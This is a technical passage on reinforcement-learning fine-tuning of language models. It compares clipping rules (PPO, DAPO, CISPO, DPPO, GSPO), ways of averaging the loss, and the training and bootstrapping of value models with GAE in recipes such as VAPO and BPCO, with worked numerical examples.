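Qi and colleagues object that this estimate depends too much on the token's initial probability. If a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, PPO clips it because its ratio is 100, although its probability has changed by less than 0.01. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 0.19, but it can go unclipped because the ratio is 0.81.

When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with GRPO, the tokens clipped most often at step 50 included "Wait", "However", "Since" and "Thus", along with numbers and mathematical symbols. Common tokens such as "the" also appeared, as they would in any list of raw counts, so the list is weak evidence that clipping disproportionately affects reasoning words.

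In a more direct test, removing the clip limits for tokens with a behaviour-policy probability below 0.1 made Qwen3-1.7B-Base learn substantially faster. This supports the claim that ratio clipping constrains rare tokens too tightly, a problem two earlier methods had tried to fix.

### A higher upper limit

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, raises the upper clip range from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. Under the usual range, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. The higher limit makes a modest difference for rare tokens. If every batch raised a token exactly to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 16 batches instead of 22.

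In *DAPO*, adding the higher limit to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36% to 38%. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025), which trains the same base model with a value model, reached 60%, and removing the higher limit lowered that to 46%. The benefit of the higher limit seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training recipe, which was weaker in DAPO's test than in VAPO's.

The DAPO team kept the lower limit tight because they expected a wider one to push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero and leave the policy with too little variety. Experiments by Qi and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B-Base only partly support this. Removing only the upper limit for rare tokens hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but performance later dropped as the policy lost variety. With both limits removed, learning was fast and stable.

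### Clipping the weight and keeping the gradient

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports the same problem. Words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a change of direction in the reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. MiniMax made 16 updates on each batch, and these tokens tended to pass the clip limit after the first update and then contribute nothing to the other 15. Raising the upper clip limit helped less in this set-up than it had for DAPO.

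MiniMax's solution, clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), puts a cap on the ratio but never removes a token's gradient:

$$L_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\operatorname{sg}\big[\min(w_t,\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\,\hat A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The stop-gradient operator $\operatorname{sg}$ holds the capped ratio constant during differentiation. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, the update therefore still pushes that probability up, with a weight of 1.3 or the cap, whichever is lower. The cap slightly biases the gradient, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as trading some bias for lower variance.

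In MiniMax's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME in half as many training steps. MiniMax still uses it, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also uses it, citing a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best eventual performance among recent methods.

But CISPO has no trust region, because a token keeps contributing gradient no matter how far its probability has moved. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that weighting by the ratio also favours tokens that have already moved in the desired direction. Given the same positive advantage, a token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.24 gets a weight of 1.2, while one that has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10 gets 0.5, even though the second needs to rise further. This objection also applies to tokens that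 PPO does not clip.

### Limiting the change in probability

Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), the replacement that Qi and colleagues propose, keeps PPO's test of direction but changes the test of distance. It removes a token's gradient only if the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the divergence between the two policies exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version looks only at the sampled token:

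$$\big|\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\mu(a_t\mid s_t)\big| > \delta$$

Limiting the absolute change in a token's probability requires only the old and new probabilities that PPO already uses. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes this as PPO with the clip range divided by the token's old probability. With a threshold of 0.15, a token that started at 0.20 can move anywhere between 0.05 and 0.35. The same threshold allows a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 but not a fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Another version measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies, treating each as a choice between the sampled token and all others. Versions that track the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

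Qi and colleagues first tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve sometimes, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% on them. DPPO did, but CISPO collapsed, and an uncapped version of the same update collapsed later. The team then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilize the uncapped version. They found that they only needed to block updates with a negative advantage on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of updates.

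That result shows how much damage a few large drops in probability can do, but it does not favour DPPO over PPO. A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it started at 0.5 or higher, so its ratio is then at most 0.5 and ordinary clipping would block it too. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* provides a better comparison, using the same kind of test with a value model as the baseline. The reward collapsed under PPO's clipping and remained stable when DPPO replaced it.

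In five larger experiments, Qi and colleagues trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO learned faster and finished higher than GRPO with the raised upper limit in all five. GRPO collapsed in one experiment and CISPO in another. DPPO also did better than GRPO when trained with a learned reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model, its length-corrected win rate was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. These scores come from step 150, because later checkpoints earned more reward but did worse on AlpacaEval.

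The large mathematics experiments support only part of the argument. In four of the five, the simple version used a threshold of 0.2, which allows even the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. A fall in probability of more than 0.2 always takes the ratio below 0.8, so this setting never blocks a fall that GRPO's clipping would allow. The simple version's advantage in those four experiments therefore can't come from tighter limits on likely tokens, and probably comes from letting the probabilities of rare tokens change more. The KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, does block the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, and it also beat the other methods.

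Zhou and colleagues obtained similar results in July 2026. GRPO with the raised limit collapsed in both of their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used low-precision arithmetic as a stress test, while the divergence-based methods stayed stable. They also changed the test of direction. Raising one token's probability lowers others, so an update can bring the two policies closer overall while moving the sampled token further away. For the KL divergence, the direction of the change depends on

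$$\dot D = (\pi_k-\mu_k)+\sum_i \pi_i(\mu_i-\pi_i),$$

where $k$ is the sampled token and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The first term has the same sign as the ratio minus 1, so PPO's test amounts to ignoring the sum. A positive $\dot D$ means that raising the sampled token's probability would increase the divergence.

This refinement affects few tokens. In an average batch, 1,435 tokens were outside the trust region, and the two tests disagreed on about 82. Of the disputed tokens that the new test kept, 34.2% then diverged further, compared with 36.9% of those that the old test kept. Accuracy still improved in all four main experiments. Qi and Zhou co-wrote all three papers on DPPO, so the case for it would be stronger if other groups repeated the comparisons.

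### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to calculating ratios token by token at all. The reward belongs to the whole response, they argue, and a weight based on one sampled token per position adds noise that builds up over a long response. Such a weight is still correct on average for the choice of that token, so the objection is about variance. Their method, GSPO, gives a response $y_i$ of $|y_i|$ tokens the geometric mean of its token ratios:

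$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

It then applies PPO's clipping to $s_i$, so every token in a response has the same weight, and clipping removes either all of the response's tokens or none.

Averaging over a response keeps this ratio very close to 1, so GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range. Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has a positive advantage. If one token has a ratio of 1.3 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the response ratio is about 1.0003, which is within the limits. With two such tokens it is about 1.0005, which exceeds the upper limit, so clipping removes the whole response from the update.

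In the Qwen team's experiment, GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet reached higher accuracy with the same amount of computation. The model was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. In one such model with 48 layers, about 10% of the chosen subnetworks changed after each update, which made token ratios swing widely. GRPO needed a workaround that reused the old choice of subnetworks, while GSPO trained normally without it. The team used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

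The benefit seems to come from the clipping rather than the weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type using GSPO's clipping, with and without the response ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The overlap is unsurprising if most of the unclipped weights are so close to 1.

The next table applies each rule to the example from Qi and colleagues. The rise has a positive advantage, and the fall has a negative one. For GSPO, we assume the token is in a 1,000-token response where every other token has a ratio of 1.

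| Rule | Rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 | Fall from 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, range 0.2 | Blocked (ratio 100) | Kept (ratio 0.81) |
| DAPO, upper range 0.28 | Blocked | Kept |
| CISPO, weight capped at 5 | Kept with weight 5 | Kept with weight 0.81 |
| DPPO, threshold 0.15 | Kept (change of 0.0099) | Blocked (change of 0.19) |
| DPPO, threshold 0.2 | Kept | Kept |
| GSPO | Whole response blocked (1.0046) | Whole response kept (0.9998) |

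### Averaging over tokens or over responses

The loss must also combine tokens from responses of different lengths. GRPO originally averaged the terms within each response and then averaged the responses, while DAPO averages over all tokens at once. Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the clipped term for token $t$ of response $i$, and let $n_i$ be the number of tokens in that response. For $G$ responses with $N$ tokens in all, the two formulas are

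$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\Big(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}.$$

Suppose one response has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000. Averaging by response gives each token in the short one a weight of 1/2,000 and each token in the long one 1/20,000. Averaging by token gives all of them 1/11,000.

The policy gradient at the start of this section sums over the tokens of a response without dividing by its length, so averaging over each response's tokens distorts it. Dividing by length gives each token a stronger push in short correct responses and a weaker penalty in long wrong ones, which favors longer responses when the answer is wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may explain part of the growth in response length during training like R1-Zero's, which many had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. The paper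 also found the same division by length in many open-source implementations of PPO.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when the loss was averaged by response in experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong responses were much longer than correct ones. The DAPO team also found that this averaging failed to suppress very long responses full of gibberish and repetition. Averaging by token instead raised their accuracy only from 41% to 42%, but they kept it because training was more stable and response length grew more steadily. In VAPO, going back to averaging by response lowered accuracy from 60% to 53%.

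CISPO averages by token. GSPO changes the ratio, but its gradient still divides by the length of each response, so the length bias remains. Averaging by token does give long responses more total influence. In the example above, the 10,000-token response supplies ten elevenths of the terms in the update.

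## Estimating advantages with a value model

A value model predicts the expected reward after every token the policy generates, so it can give each token its own advantage, whereas a group average gives every token in a response the same one.

### What the value model predicts

In the usual construction, described in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), the value model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the layer that outputs next-token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number. It processes a finished response in one pass and makes a prediction at every position, based only on the text up to that point.

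It learns by regression on the rewards that rollouts earned:

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\big(V_\phi(s_t)-G_t\big)^2$$

Here $V_\phi(s_t)$ is the prediction of a value model with weights $\phi$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $G_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ onwards. With an outcome reward, $G_t$ is the final reward at every position, so the targets for a rollout on 17 × 24 are all 1 if it is correct and all 0 if it is wrong. Just after "17 × 4 =", a quarter of the targets are 1 and the rest are 0. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is their mean, 0.25, which is the true value.

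Two rollouts rarely share a long stretch of text, so the value model has to generalise from similar partial solutions. The correct values also change as the policy improves. For example, when the policy gets better at computing 17 × 4, the value just before that step rises, so the value model has to keep training to stay accurate.

Many implementations also clip this loss. With the clipping range of 0.2 that Kazemnejad and colleagues used, a prediction that started at 0.5 with a target of 1 gets no more gradient once it passes 0.7. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tests value models that generate text instead of outputting a number directly. These models had lower prediction error at every model size tested.

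### From predictions to advantages

The *temporal-difference error* compares the predictions before and after a token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward for token $t$ is $r_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. It is usually 1 in language-model training. The value after the last token is 0 because no reward remains. With an outcome reward, the error for each token is the change in predicted success, except for the last token, where it is the final reward minus the last prediction. If the value model were exact, these errors would be the true advantages, such as the 0.75 for writing 68.

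When the value model is inexact, it can help to look further ahead before consulting it. The $k$-step estimate adds up the rewards for $k$ tokens and uses the prediction only after that:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) \qquad (\gamma = 1)$$

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, averages these estimates. The $k$-step estimate gets a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, and the one that reaches the end of the response gets whatever weight remains. The average simplifies to a sum of temporal-difference errors:

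$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Programs compute the advantage estimate from the last token backwards with the rule $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* derives. Using the value model's later predictions in place of the final reward is called *bootstrapping*, and the estimate relies on it more when $\lambda$ is lower.

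Take a response of four tokens with a final reward of 1 and no discounting.

| Token | Value before it | Error (λ = 0) | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

At λ = 0.5, the fourth token's advantage is its own error, 0.2. The third token's is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the second's is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, and the first's is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. At λ = 1, each token's advantage is its own error plus all later errors. The intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the final reward minus the value before the token, so the second token's advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

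Predicted success fell from 0.6 to 0.3 after that second token, yet at λ = 1 the update makes the token more probable because it gets full credit for the recovery that the third and fourth tokens produced. At λ = 0.5, it gets only enough of that credit to cancel the fall.

### Variance and bias

The 0.4 is misleading for this one rollout, but λ = 1 is correct on average. If the predictions are right, 30% of continuations from that point succeed and give the second token 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while the other 70% fail and give it 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The average is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, the same as the temporal-difference error. But the individual estimates are so noisy that it would take 21 rollouts through the same two tokens to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.1.

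With λ = 0, a single rollout gives the correct advantage of −0.3 if the prediction of 0.3 is right. If the true value after the second token is instead 0.9, the token's advantage is 0.3, but λ = 0 still gives −0.3, however many rollouts the run collects. With λ = 1, the average would be 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is correct. Schulman and colleagues call bias "more pernicious" than variance because more data doesn't remove it.

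Only predictions made after the token can cause this bias. The prediction before it is a baseline, so an error there adds noise but no bias. A run with λ = 1 can therefore have an unbiased gradient even with a poor value model. But a discount factor below 1 biases the gradient even when the value model is perfect.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured both effects in simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories. They describe each estimator by two numbers. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity between its average gradient and the true one, which is 1 if they point the same way. Its noise scale $\nu$ is its variance divided by the squared length of its average gradient. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine similarity to the true gradient is roughly

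$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Suppose a bootstrapped estimator has $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 400$, and an unbiased one has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. With 100 trajectories, the bootstrapped estimator has the higher alignment, 0.27 compared with 0.16. With 10,000, the unbiased estimator has the higher alignment, 0.85 compared with 0.59. On a simulated running robot, bootstrapped estimators were always less well aligned than a group average, which does no bootstrapping, but they were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The ones that bootstrapped most heavily lost more alignment as training went on.

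### The final reward in long responses

According to Yuan and colleagues, PPO's usual λ of 0.95 comes from robot and Atari tasks, where rewards accumulate, so the totals vary a great deal and reducing variance matters more. A verifier instead gives a single reward between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues give upper bounds on the variance of the plain policy gradient. These bounds grow with the cube of the episode length when rewards accumulate, but only linearly when there is one bounded reward.

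The final reward enters GAE only through the last temporal-difference error, and for a token 100 positions earlier that error has a weight of

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

At 1,000 positions, the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³. In a long response, an early token's advantage therefore consists almost entirely of changes in the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens.

The same setting can also keep the reward from reaching the value model. Many implementations train the value model on the advantage estimate plus its old prediction, $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$, instead of the observed reward. For the four tokens above, λ = 0.5 gives targets of 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, although the response earned a reward of 1. Yuan and colleagues therefore use λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The next section covers this and other recipes.

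*VAPO* keeps λ below 1 for the policy but ties it to the length $L$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly how many tokens ahead the estimate looks. A λ of 0.95 looks 20 tokens ahead in any response. The rule makes this distance $\alpha L$, a fixed multiple of the response's length. At the first token, the weight left on the final reward is

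$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\Big)^{L-1}\approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

which hardly depends on the length. Published settings of α differ widely. Qi and colleagues chose 0.4 in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used 1.5 for a method that also helped to train the open model GLM-5.2.

| α | Source | λ for 1,000 tokens | λ for 10,000 tokens | Weight on the final reward at the first token |
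|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *VAPO* | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | Hou and colleagues | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

*VAPO* scored 60% on the 2024 AIME with its length-based rule for λ and 45% without it. ByteDance justifies the rule by arguing that a fixed λ of 0.95 reduces the reward's weight to almost nothing, but with ByteDance's choice of α, the rule does the same at the start of a response. The gain more likely comes from later tokens. In a 10,000-token response, a λ of 0.95 gives the final reward a weight of at least 0.1 for only the last 45 tokens, while the rule's λ of 0.998 does so for about the last 1,150.

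Evidence from other runs mostly favours keeping λ close to 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values between 0.95 and 1 on responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and 1 worked best. In the control tasks of Wei and colleagues, λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Qi and colleagues found a benefit from moderate bootstrapping in their stability test on a small set of problems. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted those problems fastest, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy held up but training was slower, and α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

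GAE needs a further change when the policy uses tools, because some of the text in a rollout comes from the tools. Hou and colleagues skip that text by comparing the prediction at the last token of one action with the prediction at the first token of the next, so the estimate never depends on a value predicted in the middle of a tool's output. They also tried two versions that give all the tokens in a turn the same advantage. After 400 steps, the better of these scored 87.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 89.8% when each token had a separate advantage.

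### How accurate the predictions are

A language model can restart from any point in a response, so researchers can check a value model directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues took partial solutions to MATH problems, had the policy finish each one 256 times, and used the share of correct answers as the true value. They compared this with the predictions of a value model from a carefully tuned PPO run on DeepSeekMath 7B.

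Early in training, few of the value model's predictions came within 0.05 of the true value, and the share that did never rose above 65%. The model often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising and promising ones as hopeless. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text varies more between rollouts. The researchers suspect that the model had partly memorised how solutions to the training problems begin.

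In a harder test, the value model had to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same partial solution. For most of the run, it did so barely more often than chance (20%). Bootstrapping relies on this kind of comparison, so the result fits the finding that λ = 1 worked best in these experiments.

VinePPO replaces the value model with fresh continuations. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy finishes the solution nine times, and the average reward is the estimated value. A step's advantage is the estimate at its end minus the estimate at its start, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The policy does not train on the extra continuations. In one example, the policy had to find $g(4)$ from a formula for $g(f(x))$. It set $x$ to 4 instead of setting $f(x)$ to 4, and that step had an advantage of −0.6.

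VinePPO's estimates, each based on nine samples, came within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90% of the time. This accuracy is possible only because most partial solutions are nearly certain to succeed or fail. When the true chance of success is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss by more than 0.05. But the estimates are unbiased, and they identified the best of five next steps far more reliably than the value model did.

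VinePPO's better estimates led to higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO achieved on MATH and GSM8K, with both DeepSeekMath 7B and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath.

| On MATH | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Time per step, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time to match it | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

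Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the difference to the value estimates, which they say are all that changed. But their PPO runs used λ = 1, so the value model served only as a baseline, while VinePPO subtracts one estimate from the next, much as PPO does with λ = 0. The two methods therefore differ in how they use the values as well as in where the values come from. The comparison also covers only short responses. A response twice as long has about twice as many steps, each with about twice as much text left to generate, so the compute needed to sample fresh continuations grows roughly with the square of the length.

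### Explained variance

None of these weaknesses showed up in the usual check on a value model, its *explained variance*:

$$\text{EV} = 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(G_t-V(s_t)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(G_t)}$$

An explained variance of 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the target $G_t$, and 0 means they do no better than a constant guess. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 in the runs by Kazemnejad and colleagues, which used the true values as the target. A value model can score this well by telling easy problems from hard ones and solutions that are going well from those that aren't. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. Explained variance is then 0.86, but errors of that size hide the difference between two next steps whose values are 0.05 apart.

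The score also depends on the target. Observed rewards are partly random, and no value model can predict the random part. If the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, even perfect predictions from the prompt explain only 64% of the variance. Bootstrapped targets can inflate the score because they contain the value model's own earlier predictions. In a run by Qi and colleagues with targets at λ = 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable.

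Poor ranking of next steps may not be a permanent limit of value models. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) relies on a value model to rank them. Once a problem meets the method's readiness criteria, the policy writes several short continuations of the same partial solution, and the value model's prediction at the end of each one replaces the final reward. Where possible, the value model also takes earlier successful solutions to the problem as input. The method's average score peaked at 20.57%, compared with 18.50% for GRPO. The gain is small, but a value model that ranked continuations no better than chance would be unlikely to produce it.

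## Making the value model work on long solutions

PPO with a value model can fail badly on long solutions with the settings common in training on human preferences. Yuan and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-32B with λ at 0.95 and a value model copied from a trained reward model. As soon as training started, responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell. This collapse has two main causes, and later papers found other weaknesses in how teams train value models.

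### Why the responses shrink

A reward model is trained only on finished responses, so it tends to give a partial solution a low score simply because it is incomplete. If it is used as the value model, its predictions rise as the text grows, even when the chance of success stays the same. Each rise produces a positive temporal-difference error. Yuan and colleagues found that advantages were more inflated for earlier tokens. Their verifier's reward did not depend on length, so they attributed the drop in response length to these inflated advantages.

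The choice between stopping and continuing shows how this could happen. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the policy has an answer that is right half the time, and further checking would make no difference. If the policy stops, it gets the actual reward, which averages 0.5. If it checks for several hundred more tokens, a λ of 0.95 leaves almost none of the final reward in the estimate for continuing, so that estimate depends mainly on the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. If these are about 0.3 because the text looks unfinished, stopping appears better by 0.2.

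### Pretraining and separate λ values

Yuan and colleagues corrected the value model's starting point by pretraining it. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the value model on the observed rewards until its loss settled. They started updating the policy only after this pretraining. The value model's loss dropped quickly at first, which they attribute to the model learning the range of the rewards, and then more slowly as it learned which tokens help.

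The slow stage of pretraining affected AIME accuracy. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150 steps, but the evidence is thin because pass@32 and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, hardly differed between 100 and 150 pretraining steps.

Their other fix was to use two λ values. They set λ to 1 for the value model's targets, so that the final reward reaches early tokens, and to less than 1 for the policy's advantages. They called the resulting method value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

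| Method, 8,000-token context | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 49.0% comes from a run with a 16,000-token context. GRPO scored 38.9% at that length.

The table's second row seems to show what happens when the policy's advantages use no bootstrapping. It probably doesn't test bootstrapped targets, because its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those of a run with λ = 1 for both networks. With the value model's λ fixed at 1, a policy λ of 0.9 gave 34.3%, while 0.95 and 0.99 gave 41.3% and 41.9%.

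### What each change contributes

*VAPO* kept both repairs and added five other changes. The table shows its accuracy on the 2024 AIME when ByteDance removed one change at a time.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate λ values | 33% |
| Without length-based λ | 45% |
| Without the higher upper clip limit | 46% |
| Without averaging the loss over tokens | 53% |
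| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| With one response per prompt instead of 16 | 55% |
| Plain PPO | 5% |
| DAPO, which has no value model | 50% |

Without pretraining, the policy collapsed much as it did under plain PPO. The seven drops add up to 123 points, but VAPO beats plain PPO by only 55, so the changes depend on one another. A row therefore does not show how much its change would add to a different recipe. Three runs of the full version all peaked at 60 to 61%.

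VAPO beat DAPO only with most of these changes in place. Without the length-based λ, it scored 5 points lower than DAPO.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided both causes of the collapse with a simpler setup. They started the value model from the base model instead of a reward model, and set λ to 1 for both networks. With λ = 1, a poor value model adds noise but can't make stopping look better than continuing. They used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

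Their 32-billion-parameter model beat the one DeepSeek trained from the same base with its R1-Zero method. It scored higher on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the hardest GPQA questions, and needed only a tenth of the training steps. *VAPO* counters that the recipe only matches methods that have no value model.

Setting λ = 1 worked well for Hu and colleagues but lowered scores by about 12 points for Yuan and colleagues. The size of each update may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 128 prompts and used all 8,192 for one policy update, whereas each update in VAPO used 512. Averaging over 16 times as many rollouts removes much of the noise that bootstrapping is meant to reduce. Hu and colleagues also updated the value model 12 times for each policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate, which helped it keep up with the policy.

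### Better material for pretraining

The initial policy may produce too few correct long responses to train the value model well. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses from a 35-billion-parameter policy before and after reinforcement learning. Among responses longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct before training and 61.8% were correct after 1,600 updates. A value model pretrained only on the initial policy's responses could easily learn to predict that long responses will be wrong.

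They therefore pretrained the value model on responses from policies of different strengths, saved from earlier experiments. This model predicted rewards better early in the run, although one pretrained only on the initial policy's responses gradually caught up. The policies trained with these two value models finished with average scores of 80.8% and 79.9% on seven benchmarks. The more varied set was also five times as large, so variety may not explain the whole gain. A team doing its first run would also have no stronger policies to collect responses from.

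The value model's new output layer can disrupt pretraining too. In the same 35-billion-parameter model, this layer had only 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99% of the gradient's squared length during the first ten updates. Optimisers usually scale down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, so a very large gradient in the output layer also shrinks the updates to the rest of the network.

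Shen and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights from 0.01 to about 0.0005, which lowered the average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45. Raising the limit on the gradient's length from 1 to 10 cut the share of updates that were scaled down from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was the same.

The amount of pretraining varies widely between recipes. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it in their small stability test but used 15 iterations in larger runs. Shen and colleagues used 327,680 responses to pretrain the 35-billion-parameter value model.

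### Bounded predictions and honest targets

Qi and colleagues looked for further causes of instability by changing one part of the recipe at a time in their small stability test. After replacing PPO's clipping with DPPO, they set λ to 0.99, which made training unstable again because errors in the value model now affected the advantages. They used this setting to stress-test the other changes in their recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO).

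**Bound the predictions.** A value model usually ends in a linear layer, which can output any number. With rewards of 0 and 1, a prediction of 3 or −2 is impossible as an expected reward, yet the unbounded value model did make predictions outside the range. BPCO passes the layer's output $z$ through a function that keeps it between the lowest and highest possible rewards:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big)$$

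With rewards of 0 and 1, an output of 0 becomes 0.5 and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. This change removed the extreme predictions and let the training reward approach 1.

Qi and colleagues then set λ = 1 for the value model's targets, as Yuan and colleagues had, so that the model trained on observed rewards. Rewards became more stable and training converged faster. Explained variance, which had been close to 1 under the old targets, fell to a more believable level because they now measured it against the observed rewards.

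The two scores can differ widely. Take a value model that predicts 0.9 all the way through half of the responses and 0.1 all the way through the others, with no relation to which are correct. Half of each group is correct. At λ = 0.99, the target for a token far from the end is almost entirely an average of the predictions over the next few hundred tokens, which is again 0.9 or 0.1. The predictions match their targets, so explained variance is close to 1. Against the observed rewards, it is

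$$1-\frac{0.41}{0.25} = -0.64,$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the rewards and 0.41 is the variance of the prediction errors. A constant guess of 0.5 would do better.

**Advantages are better left unnormalised.** Many implementations normalise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. As the policy masters the problems, the true advantages shrink towards zero. The updates should shrink with them, but normalisation prevents that. If the standard deviation has fallen to 0.02 and most of the remaining variation is noise, dividing by 0.02 makes that noise 50 times larger. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage negative.

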